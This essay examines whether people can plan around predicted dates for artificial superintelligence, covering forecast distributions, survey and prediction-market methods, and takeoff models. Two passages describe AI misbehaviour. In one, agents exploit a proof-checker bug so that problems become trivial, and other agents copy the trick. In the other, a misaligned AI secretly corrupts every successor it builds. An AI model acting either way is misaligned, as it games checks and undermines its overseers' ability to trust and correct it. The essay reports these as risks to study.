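# Can people plan around a date for the arrival of artificial superintelligence?

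## What a date for superintelligence means, and what planning around one assumes

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies predict the year it will arrive. People hear these predictions when they have decisions to make, such as which degree to choose, how to draft a law or how much to save. They need to know whether they can treat a predicted year, such as 2027 or 2040, as a deadline.

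The years 2027 and 2040 both come from one small research group, the AI Futures Project, but the thirteen years between them are not a change in its forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI progress reaches superhuman AI in 2027. They explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, and that the date by which they gave even odds was later. The year 2040 comes from *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments hold it back until 2040.

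### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Forecasters define AGI and superintelligence differently, so a date means little without its definition. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as outperforming large, well-organised groups of experts, and illustrates the scale with tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead compares superintelligence with the best individual humans, which is how the term is used here. A system could meet this definition and still fall short of DeepMind's.

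Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, not its test scores. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord loosely defines it as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. Ord chose this threshold with planners in mind. Most plans should produce results before the world changes that much, and those that take longer will probably be heavily disrupted.

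In this field, a timeline is a forecast of an arrival date, and the useful ones give a probability for each year. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI (AGI) to superintelligence. Guesses about how long it would take range from months to decades, so a date for AGI does not by itself give a date for superintelligence.

### How years came into circulation

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but the forecast is hard to call refuted because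 Good put the odds only somewhat above even.

Vinge (1993) was more exact in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" for the point at which intelligence greater than ours drives progress and our models of the future stop working. He expected such intelligence within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware was improving steadily. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

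The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred to name single years. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument, he extrapolated the price of computation, guessed how much computation would disrupt human society, and arrived at a singularity around 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Years later, he told Science Friday that he was still "sticking with" 2045.

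By April 2025, when Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, predictions of specific years had moved from books into company strategy. The report opens by noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues described the project as "an impossible task", like predicting the course of a third world war. They thought it was still worth trying because others could publicly dispute concrete claims and later check who was right. The year in the title became much more widely known than this explanation.

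### Four assumptions inside a deadline

A person who plans around a year as a fixed threshold takes four things for granted.

For a date to mean something, the event has to be a recognisable moment. Ord compares the approach to AGI with hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud. From the valley, they can clearly distinguish "inside the cloud" from "above the cloud" and pack for each. On the slope, the mist thickens gradually and nobody can say exactly when they entered it. AGI can likewise be a useful concept for planning when it is far off but a poor one when it is close. People already disagree about whether it has arrived. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that counted existing systems as AGI. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and suspect that a series of upheavals may describe the change better than a single large step.

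How accurately planners need to know the date depends mainly on lead time, meaning how long a preparation takes from its start until it works. A firm that can change a supplier in six months can tolerate an error of several years, provided it gets some warning. A government that needs eight years to train inspectors has to start long before the forecasts settle, if they ever do.

The third assumption is that the date does not depend on what people do, just as the date of an eclipse does not. *AI 2040* contradicts this assumption, since two governments move the arrival of superintelligence by ten years within a single scenario. Vinge argued instead that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first, and that even governments in "deadly fear" of the outcome would not halt progress. If Vinge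 is right, a planner can treat the date almost as a natural fact and only has to forecast it.

Last, planning around a date assumes that the effects that matter to the plan will arrive close to that date. Many of them may come well before it. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. Today's AI abilities would then become cheap even if the best models stopped improving, and an accountant or translator could lose a living to them even if superintelligence never arrived. Other effects could come well after the date, because a capability can exist inside one company for some time before hospitals, courts or factories work any differently.

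A plan can often still work if one of its assumptions is false, but each false assumption requires a different change. If the date is uncertain, planners need to hedge by putting some effort into cases other than the most likely one. If the date depends on decisions, they need to watch those decisions and perhaps try to influence them. The following sections therefore test the four assumptions separately.

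### A deadline, a rate, and neither

The year-2000 computer problem had an unusually clear deadline. To save storage, programmers had written years with two digits, so many programs would not recognise the year 2000. Government Executive's *Year 2000 Deadline Not Negotiable* (1997) described the repair as the US government's largest information technology project up to then. Everyone knew the date and no decision could move it, so GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, could set out the work in order: list the critical systems, draw up conversion plans, find the staff and money, and test everything before January 1, 2000. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), testimony from later that month, reported that few failures had harmed the public. Even in this case the fourth assumption held only roughly, because some business processes had yet to run in full and other risky dates lay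 ahead.

The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *ShakeAlert* (2018), says that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, where a prediction must state the date and time, the place and the magnitude. USGS scientists can only calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a number of years. For the San Francisco Bay Area, Aagaard, Blair and colleagues (2016), in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, put the chance of a major earthquake in that period at 72%. White (2026), in *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*, reports a new USGS figure of 74% over the next thirty years for earthquakes above magnitude 6.7, and quotes the seismologist Lucy Jones as saying that it could be another hundred years or "it could be tomorrow". If the risk is the same every year, the new figure works out to a little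 over 4% a year.

People can prepare for an earthquake without knowing its date. Strengthening buildings protects people whenever an earthquake comes, so USGS focuses on long-term mitigation and safer structures. This works because scientists agree on what counts as magnitude 6.7, they have a record of past earthquakes and maps of the faults, and the decisions of city councils don't affect the faults.

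Superintelligence has no settled definition. It has also never existed, so forecasters can't use past frequency and have to extrapolate from trends in computing and AI performance or rely on judgement. The USGS standard is a useful check on their forecasts. A claim that "AGI will arrive in 2029" gives a date but no equivalent of a magnitude, so its author can claim success for almost anything. USGS makes the same complaint about amateur earthquake predictors, who claim success when an event remotely fits what they said.

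The comparison means that a probability for superintelligence deserves less trust than the Bay Area's 74%, even when both are given to the same number of digits, though it does not rule out forecasting. A planner also cannot simply copy either of the older methods, because working backwards requires a date and standing protection requires a fairly clear idea of the threat.

### What one forecast looks like

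Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the first-named author of *AI 2027*, publishes a full probability distribution as well as a year. The distribution Ord reproduces is for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI. This is somewhat below superintelligence. Four points describe the distribution.

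| Point on the forecast | Year | Chance that the AI exists by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2027 | 10% |
| Peak (the most likely single year) | 2028 | 27% |
| Median (even odds) | 2030 | 50% |
| 90th percentile | after 2050 | 90% |

The peak, or mode, is the most probable year. The median splits the probability in half. The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the forecaster sees a one-in-five chance that the true date lies outside it. The numbers date from the start of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that April, moved the medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, but the lesson from the distribution's shape still holds.

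The curve is right-skewed, meaning it rises steeply and then declines in a long tail. The AI cannot arrive earlier than the present, but progress could take longer than expected for many reasons. The peak of such a curve comes before the median, so the chance that the AI will exist by the most likely year is below 50%. Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, gives 2028 more probability than any other year but also gives a 73% chance that the AI will not exist by then.

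Suppose an agency began a training programme in January 2026 that needed five years before it did any good. A director who had heard "2028" and took it as a deadline would cancel the programme as three years too slow. A director who had heard the median would probably cancel it too, because AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts the median at December 2030, a month before the programme is ready. Yet on the same forecast the programme has about an even chance of being ready in time, and many public projects go ahead on worse odds. A director who looked at the whole interval would ask what the agency could have in place by 2027, in case the earliest tenth of the distribution came true, and which investments would still be worth having if nothing had arrived by 2050. That director might well keep the programme and add something quicker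 alongside it.

Ord makes a similar point with US presidential terms. The forecast puts 28% on the term that ends in January 2029, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on everything later. The term that starts in January 2029 is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord suggests that a politician shown this curve would say the forecaster has "no idea when it will happen". He thinks this is a better summary than "four years", but grants that it understates what the forecast tells us. I think it understates it by a lot. Bay Area cities have reason to strengthen buildings against an earthquake risk of about 4% a year, and Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. An emergency office that trusts that number has ample reason to act, even though the forecast doesn't give it a specific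 day to plan backward from.

Even careful forecasters have reason to give wide intervals here. Genewein and colleagues point out that when growth is exponential or faster, small errors in the rate compound, so the mean or median may be of little help in a decision. If one forecaster thinks effective computing power (hardware and better algorithms together) grows tenfold a year and another thinks fivefold, their estimates differ by a factor of 32 after five years.

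Confusing the peak with the median produces false news as well as bad plans. If a reporter quotes Kokotajlo's peak one month and his median the next, the date appears to slip from 2028 to 2030 even though the forecast hasn't changed. Something like this happened in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the old date of 2027 with new estimates in the early 2030s for AI that can code autonomously, and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected to similar reports in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and elsewhere. Journalists had compared an old peak with a new figure calculated from the median settings of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, who expected later dates than Kokotajlo did. Part of the change was real, since Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030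 over the preceding nine months. The project conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new peak very prominently.

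## Deciding which event to plan for, and whether it would be a single moment

A small change in a forecasting question can move the date by almost seventy years, compared with two years when a reporter confuses a forecaster's peak with the median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

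An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job, immediately or soon afterwards. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to deployment, writing that full automation of labour also requires the economy to adopt the machines. But both survey questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", which rules out this explanation.

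Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they think the framing of the questions may explain it. Before answering, people asked about occupations had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured that job may well answer more cautiously than someone who has been thinking about "tasks". Quoting 2047 as the surveyed researchers' view leaves out their other answer to nearly the same question.

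Other forecasts differ because they are about different events. Sarma and colleagues use "AGI" mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Prediction platforms need questions that can be settled later, so they use narrower criteria, which are easier to meet and probably make their dates earlier. The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses the word for what the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI, a milestone on the way to superintelligence. Google DeepMind's definition is more demanding than either. Forecasters using these different definitions could watch the same systems develop and still disagree by years about when superintelligence arrived.

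### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people tend to merge when they give a single date. A capability exists once an AI system can perform a task, probably first inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use the capability in widespread products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

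Nobody knows how long the gaps between these stages would be. American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that measures something different, since signing up for a chatbot requires much less of a firm than reorganising a factory. Very capable AI might also shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment, so the history of electricity does not guarantee planners time to adapt.

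Security plans depend on the first stage. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so an agency that waits for the commercial release will act too late. The agency may also have trouble learning that the capability exists, because it could be confined to one company and laboratory tests may not show how well it works outside the lab.

Most decisions about hiring, purchasing and earning a living depend on the deployment of AI systems. A laboratory result does not threaten a translator's income until clients can replace the translator with a product sold at a known price.

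Policies on unemployment and retraining can follow the third stage, because governments can measure lost jobs and falling wages. But payments, training places and portable benefits take years of legislation and administration to set up, so a government must build the system before layoffs begin, even if it spends the money only afterwards. Sarma and colleagues add that retraining might fail anyway if AI automated a wide range of office work at once, because too few new jobs would appear.

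### Why there may be no single moment

Each of these stages could take years. Current AI is far better at some tasks than at others, which researchers call jaggedness. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the proof as showing that a singularity can form in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Yet Genewein and colleagues count continual learning and reliable decision-making among the large open problems. Since AI is already superhuman in many respects, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. The date of AGI would then be when AI caught up on the last few abilities the definition requires, and the abilities that matter to a particular plan might have arrived years earlier.

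The hikers in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* could not say when they had entered the cloud, which here stands for AGI, but they were still right to rope themselves together for it. Once they reach the clear air above, which stands for superintelligence, nobody doubts that they passed through the cloud. The vague edge is a problem only for an instruction that depends on it, such as "rope up when we enter the cloud". "Rope up when we can see less than a hundred metres" would work much better, and planners can likewise replace "AGI" with something observable.

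Genewein and colleagues are tentative about their picture of a series of upheavals, since it depends on progress continuing to accelerate. They are more confident that progress would not stop exactly at human level, because that would require several separate obstacles to all be hard limits. They guess, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass through it fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence, unless AI that improves AI sets off an intelligence explosion.

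The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of slow diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. Sarma and colleagues group the essay with the work of "economic skeptics", who may accept early dates for AGI but still expect economic transformation only in the 2040s or later. Diffusion takes time because firms have to reorganise, regulators have to approve new uses, manufacturers have to build robots, and workers or voters may resist. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, its effects could be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and could arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

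Economic statistics don't yet show whether AI will spread through the economy slowly or quickly. Research in Denmark found that it had minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. That fits slow diffusion, but it also fits the early years of electricity, which transformed industry even though it took decades to show up in productivity figures. The main disagreement is over whether AI will be able to do the work of adoption itself. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas those who expect rapid diffusion think a sufficiently capable AI system could adapt to each organisation and learn on the job. If so, the historical record would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

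A gradual takeoff could still be fast. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than today. Christiano reasons that AI will speed up AI research modestly before it speeds it up dramatically, and that people will see the effects. A planner would then get some warning, though perhaps only a few years.

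### Why there might be something close to a moment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead defined the speed of takeoff by how long it takes, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days and a slow one lasting decades to centuries. The two definitions can give different results for the same events, because AI could improve very quickly inside a laboratory while the economy hardly changed.

The argument for a fast takeoff is Good's intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI improves AI. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents whether such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median answer was "even chance". Respondents also gave a median chance of 10% that AI vastly better than humans in all professions would exist two years after human-level AI, and 60% that it would exist after thirty years. The typical respondent took the argument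 seriously but did not expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly.

Whether the loop could produce a date depends on how it compounds. Under exponential growth, capability rises by a constant percentage each year and doubles at regular intervals, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as capability rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before it, infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

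Let C stand for AI capability, with C = 1 at the start, and suppose that it improves according to

dC/dt = k·C^(1+e).

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant k is the initial growth rate, and e measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Dividing by C gives a growth rate of k·C^e. If e is zero, the rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If e is positive, the rate rises with capability, and solving the equation gives

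C = (1 − k·e·t)^(−1/e).

The bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(k·e), when C becomes infinite. With k = 0.5 per year, the three cases below start out almost the same.

| Years from the start | e = 0 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 12.9 | 55.9 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 32 | infinite |
| 10 | 148 | infinite | – |

A sharp change is therefore possible without any sudden discovery. With e at 0.4, capability grows 56-fold in four years and passes every finite level in the fifth, though the rule for its growth never changes. But the date depends heavily on e. Halving e to 0.2 moves the date from five years to ten, and at zero there is no date. At the end of the first year the three curves differ by no more than 6%, a gap that would be hard to detect because AI capability is so hard to measure.

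Nobody has measured e well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same equation for software quality and splits e into λ − β, where λ measures how much more progress comes from more research labour and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Li and colleagues' central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so e is 0.39. This is a small difference between two larger numbers, and modest errors in either could erase it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that in the economic theory behind the equation λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, e would be slightly negative and there would be no explosion. A higher λ may be right for AI, since better software can make automated researchers more capable as well as more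 numerous, but whether there is a date to plan for depends on that higher value.

Even with e fixed at 0.39, Li and colleagues get different dates depending on how they convert "doubling time" into a growth rate. If software starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 11.5 to 19 months. They use these numbers to illustrate the mathematics and say the numbers are not forecasts.

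They also replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random, so the model gives a probability distribution instead of a single date. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. A forecaster who could date the event to within two years when it was ten years away could date it to within two months when it was ten months away. If the forecaster is also unsure whether e is well above zero, the average waiting time can be infinite even when an explosion is certain, because values of e just above zero put the explosion extremely far in the future. An average date would then be useless to a planner.

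An observer could watch for the acceleration instead, but the warning might come late. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many improvements an observer must see to tell an accelerating process from a steady one. With e at 0.39, improvements of 10% each and a 5% error rate, the number is about 29. By then, roughly two-thirds of the time to the explosion would have passed. With improvements of 1%, the observer could detect the acceleration sooner, after about 40% of the time. Both figures assume that the observer knows the starting rate and sees every improvement as it happens, whereas outsiders see papers and product releases.

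### What bends the curve

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. According to Li and colleagues, the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but that date has passed and the population is still finite.

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes AI capability will become infinite. People who use the models expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail, as growth slows and levels off in an S-shape. A planner most needs to know how high capability rises before growth slows. If AI levelled off at a thousand times its starting capability, the rise could still feel like a single event to people living through it.

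One limit on growth is the time each cycle of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Developers have to build a new system and put it to work before it can help build the next. Ord shows that, however large each improvement is, capability cannot become infinite in finite time unless this interval shrinks rapidly towards zero. Li and colleagues likewise find that any fixed deployment delay prevents such an explosion in their models. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but there is no moment when capability becomes infinite that planners could use as a date.

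The easiest research ideas also get used up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples from AI: developers can remove duplicated text from their training data, or correct the balance between model size and data, only once. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They doubt that a similar rise in the effort needed would stop AI progress. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year.

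However, adding researchers does not make a chemical reaction run faster, and they still have to wait for large experiments to finish. They also need a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A loop that rewarded such results would make AI systems better at cheating, and research progress might stall. Governments could also slow the loop, as could shortages of data, money, energy or chips. Genewein and colleagues leave open how large all these obstacles are, so the height of the S-curve is as uncertain as its timing.

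### From AI research to every other field

If the loop works and AI becomes superhuman at AI research, it will have reached the milestone that the AI Futures Project calls the superhuman AI researcher. The project models the step from there to top-expert-dominating AI as more AI research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect later dates usually dispute this step, because they think progress in other fields will have to wait for things outside the laboratory, such as data from those fields. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, including a November 2026 report on Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, does not settle this dispute. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but has not studied it enough to take a firm side.

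AI research suits AI unusually well because much of the work happens on computers and a program can often score the result. By contrast, a negotiator may wait years to learn whether an agreement was a good one, and a surgeon cannot practise a new operation a million times on real patients. If AI needs that kind of experience to excel in such fields, it can collect it only as fast as real events happen. Superhuman AI researchers might overcome this shortage of data by inventing methods that learn from much less experience, or by building good enough simulations. Nobody has yet built such a researcher, so this remains untested.

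Genewein and colleagues offer a thought experiment that supports the sceptics. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models read, but limiting the text to scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Current AI may owe much of its success to concepts that people have already worked out. But Genewein and colleagues add that very large groups of AI systems might become superhuman together even if every individual system stayed near human level.

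The case for a broad and rapid change relies on estimates of how fast AI research capacity could grow. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year while efficiency improves about tenfold. Together these would allow the number of AIs doing research to grow about 25-fold a year, whereas total research effort currently grows by less than 5%. Once AI contributed as much research as people do, they argue, this growth would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments.

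The dispute therefore matters more for some plans than for others. A software company has little reason to rely on the bottleneck, because its field is close to AI research. A hospital has better reason to expect a delay between superhuman AI research and superhuman medicine, though nobody can yet say how long.

### The point of no return

People who plan to influence how AI turns out also have to consider the point of no return, which is the last time their actions could still change the outcome. It may come before AI meets any definition of superintelligence.

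Forethought gives the example of an agreement to share power after AGI, which is feasible only if people work on it before the intelligence explosion. A government has much less reason to sign once it has won the race than while it might still lose. Reforming slow institutions also has to start early, because faster technology doesn't make people think or negotiate faster. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

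Ord describes how people could lose control even earlier. An AI system whose goals conflicted with its developers' might deliberately corrupt every successor it helped to build. The decisive mistake would then be trusting a system that was not yet superintelligent, and people might not recognise that mistake until years later.

Suppose a treaty takes four years to negotiate, and the leading country loses its reason to sign two years before superintelligence arrives. A diplomat who expects superintelligence in 2034 then has to begin by 2028. The two-year gap is a guess, and forecasters have even less evidence for it than for the arrival date. The point of no return also differs between actors. A legislature may lose its influence while the company that runs the system still has some, and a patient waiting for a new drug may have no such point.

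### Choosing the event

A planner can avoid much of the argument about definitions by asking which change in the world would make the plan fail or succeed. Ord chose the threshold for transformative AI this way, and Forethought's *Broad Timelines* suggests another threshold, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. Either change would disrupt most careers and strategies, but a much smaller change may be enough to determine whether a narrower plan succeeds.

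A translator can no longer earn a living once enough clients can buy acceptable translations for less than the translator needs to charge. That depends on prices and deployment in one market, so it could happen long before superintelligence, or later in work such as court interpreting, where the law may require a person. A security agency's defences fail when an attacker first gets a capability they cannot stop, even if no company has announced it. A treaty works only if the parties sign it while they still need one another, so its planner should try to estimate when that need will end.

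Few of these changes have a published forecast, so a planner usually has to use a forecast for the most similar milestone and work out whether its date is too early or too late. A translator who finds a forecast for the automation of all remote work should treat its date as too late, because the market for translation could collapse before AI can do other desk jobs well.

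## Reading a forecast: how dates are produced and where they stand

Forecasts of similar events can be decades apart. In spring 2026, a large expert panel reported a median year of 2050 for AGI. That November, a group of forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both groups were informed, but they used very different methods. Forecasters may survey researchers, question a standing panel, pool predictions on a website, build a quantitative model or use their own judgment, and each method tends to produce different errors.

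### Surveys of researchers

Survey organisers ask many AI researchers for dates or probabilities and combine the answers into one curve. The largest recent survey, by Grace and colleagues, gave a median of 2047 for the automation of every task. A similar survey in 2022 had given 2060, so the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 in one year.

A survey this large shows how widely opinion varies within a field. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* notes that the 80% intervals of the combined forecasts run from years to centuries. But knowing how AI works does not make someone good at predicting when advances will come, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" bias, found in a small set of historical predictions, in which forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked. The 2047 answer, given in 2023, fits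 that pattern. People who choose to work on AI may also be more hopeful about it than others.

Surveys are also slow to reach publication. Grace and colleagues published theirs in a journal two years after collecting the answers, and a planner who quotes its 2047 date in December 2026 is quoting three-year-old opinions.

### A standing panel, and a median with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute reduces this delay by surveying the same people every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Asking the same people again helps to separate changes of mind from changes in who answers. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, for example, 74% of returning participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-level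 scale of AI's effect on society.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

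Experts give even odds of AGI by 2050 on the assumption that the panel will agree on AGI this century. Multiplying each conditional chance by 0.8 accounts for the 20% chance that it won't.

| By the year | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% when the conditional chance passes 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall median at about 2057. The true figure may be slightly earlier, since forecasters usually put less probability on each later year. The estimate is also approximate because the two medians come from separate questions, and there may be no single expert who holds both views. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047.

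The definition of AGI also needs checking, because the main text and a footnote give different ones. In the main text, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. In the footnote, it is a commercial system that exceeds the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard of skill, with no limit on cost. The Forecasting Research Institute ties its percentages to the main-text definition, so that is the one to quote with them.

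This definition is demanding. AGI would be delayed if AI lagged in even one occupation, or if a system did everything well but cost ten times as much as a person. The forecast is also for the year in which most of the panel agrees that the definition has been met, which could be some time after the system exists.

Even a panel surveyed monthly can fall behind AI progress. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that AI completes with 80% success. The experts' median forecast was that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

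### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a website where people submit forecasts and can revise them at any time. AI Impacts describes it as a reputation-based system rather than a market. The site scores forecasters for accuracy, tracks their records, and combines their predictions with a formula that gives some people more weight than others. In early December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an estimate of 15 April 2030 from about 1,900 forecasters. The October estimate had been 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability falling between March 2028 and October 2036. That range of more than eight years is too wide for the day and month of the estimate to be useful for planning.

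The date is a forecast of when an AI will pass a specific set of tests. Manifold, a rival site, lists the same criteria in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single software system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. It must also use a robot to assemble a model car, among other things.

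The Metaculus date may be too early for a planner who cares about whether AI can run a company or do original science, because an AI might pass all these tests and still be unable to do either. The date would be too late for an accountant if an AI surpassed every expert at desk work but still failed the model car test.

Manifold's small market on the same criteria has shown an "expected" year of 2036. That figure is a mean, while Metaculus reports a median. A long tail of late dates makes the mean later than the median, so the two sites could show different years even if their users agreed completely.

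Combining two published forecasts to get a new date is also risky. In October 2026, Metaculus put the first "weakly general" AI, which has to meet easier criteria than general AI, at September 2027. Its forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, from a separate question, was 28 months. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's forecast at the time for the first general AI system. One reason for this odd order is that only 357 people had answered the question about the gap, against 1,800 for weak AGI. Another is that when two waiting times both have long tails, the median of the total is usually longer than the sum of the medians.

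The main strength of these platforms is that their estimates can move within days of a new result. Sarma and colleagues credit Metaculus with good accuracy on short-term questions but doubt that this accuracy carries over to unprecedented events decades away. In one tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of structured discussion. Markets that use money have the further problem that bettors must lock up their capital until the question closes. AI Impacts adds that a market can't reward someone for correctly predicting an outcome that prevents the payout, such as human extinction, which many people think human-level AI might lead to.

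### A model worked by hand

Quantitative models start from something measurable and project it forward. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when AI developers could afford a comparable amount, with a median of around 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analyses that put newer trends into such models give central estimates around 2030. Readers can inspect the reasoning, but estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of ten or more, and modest changes in them can move the projected date by decades.

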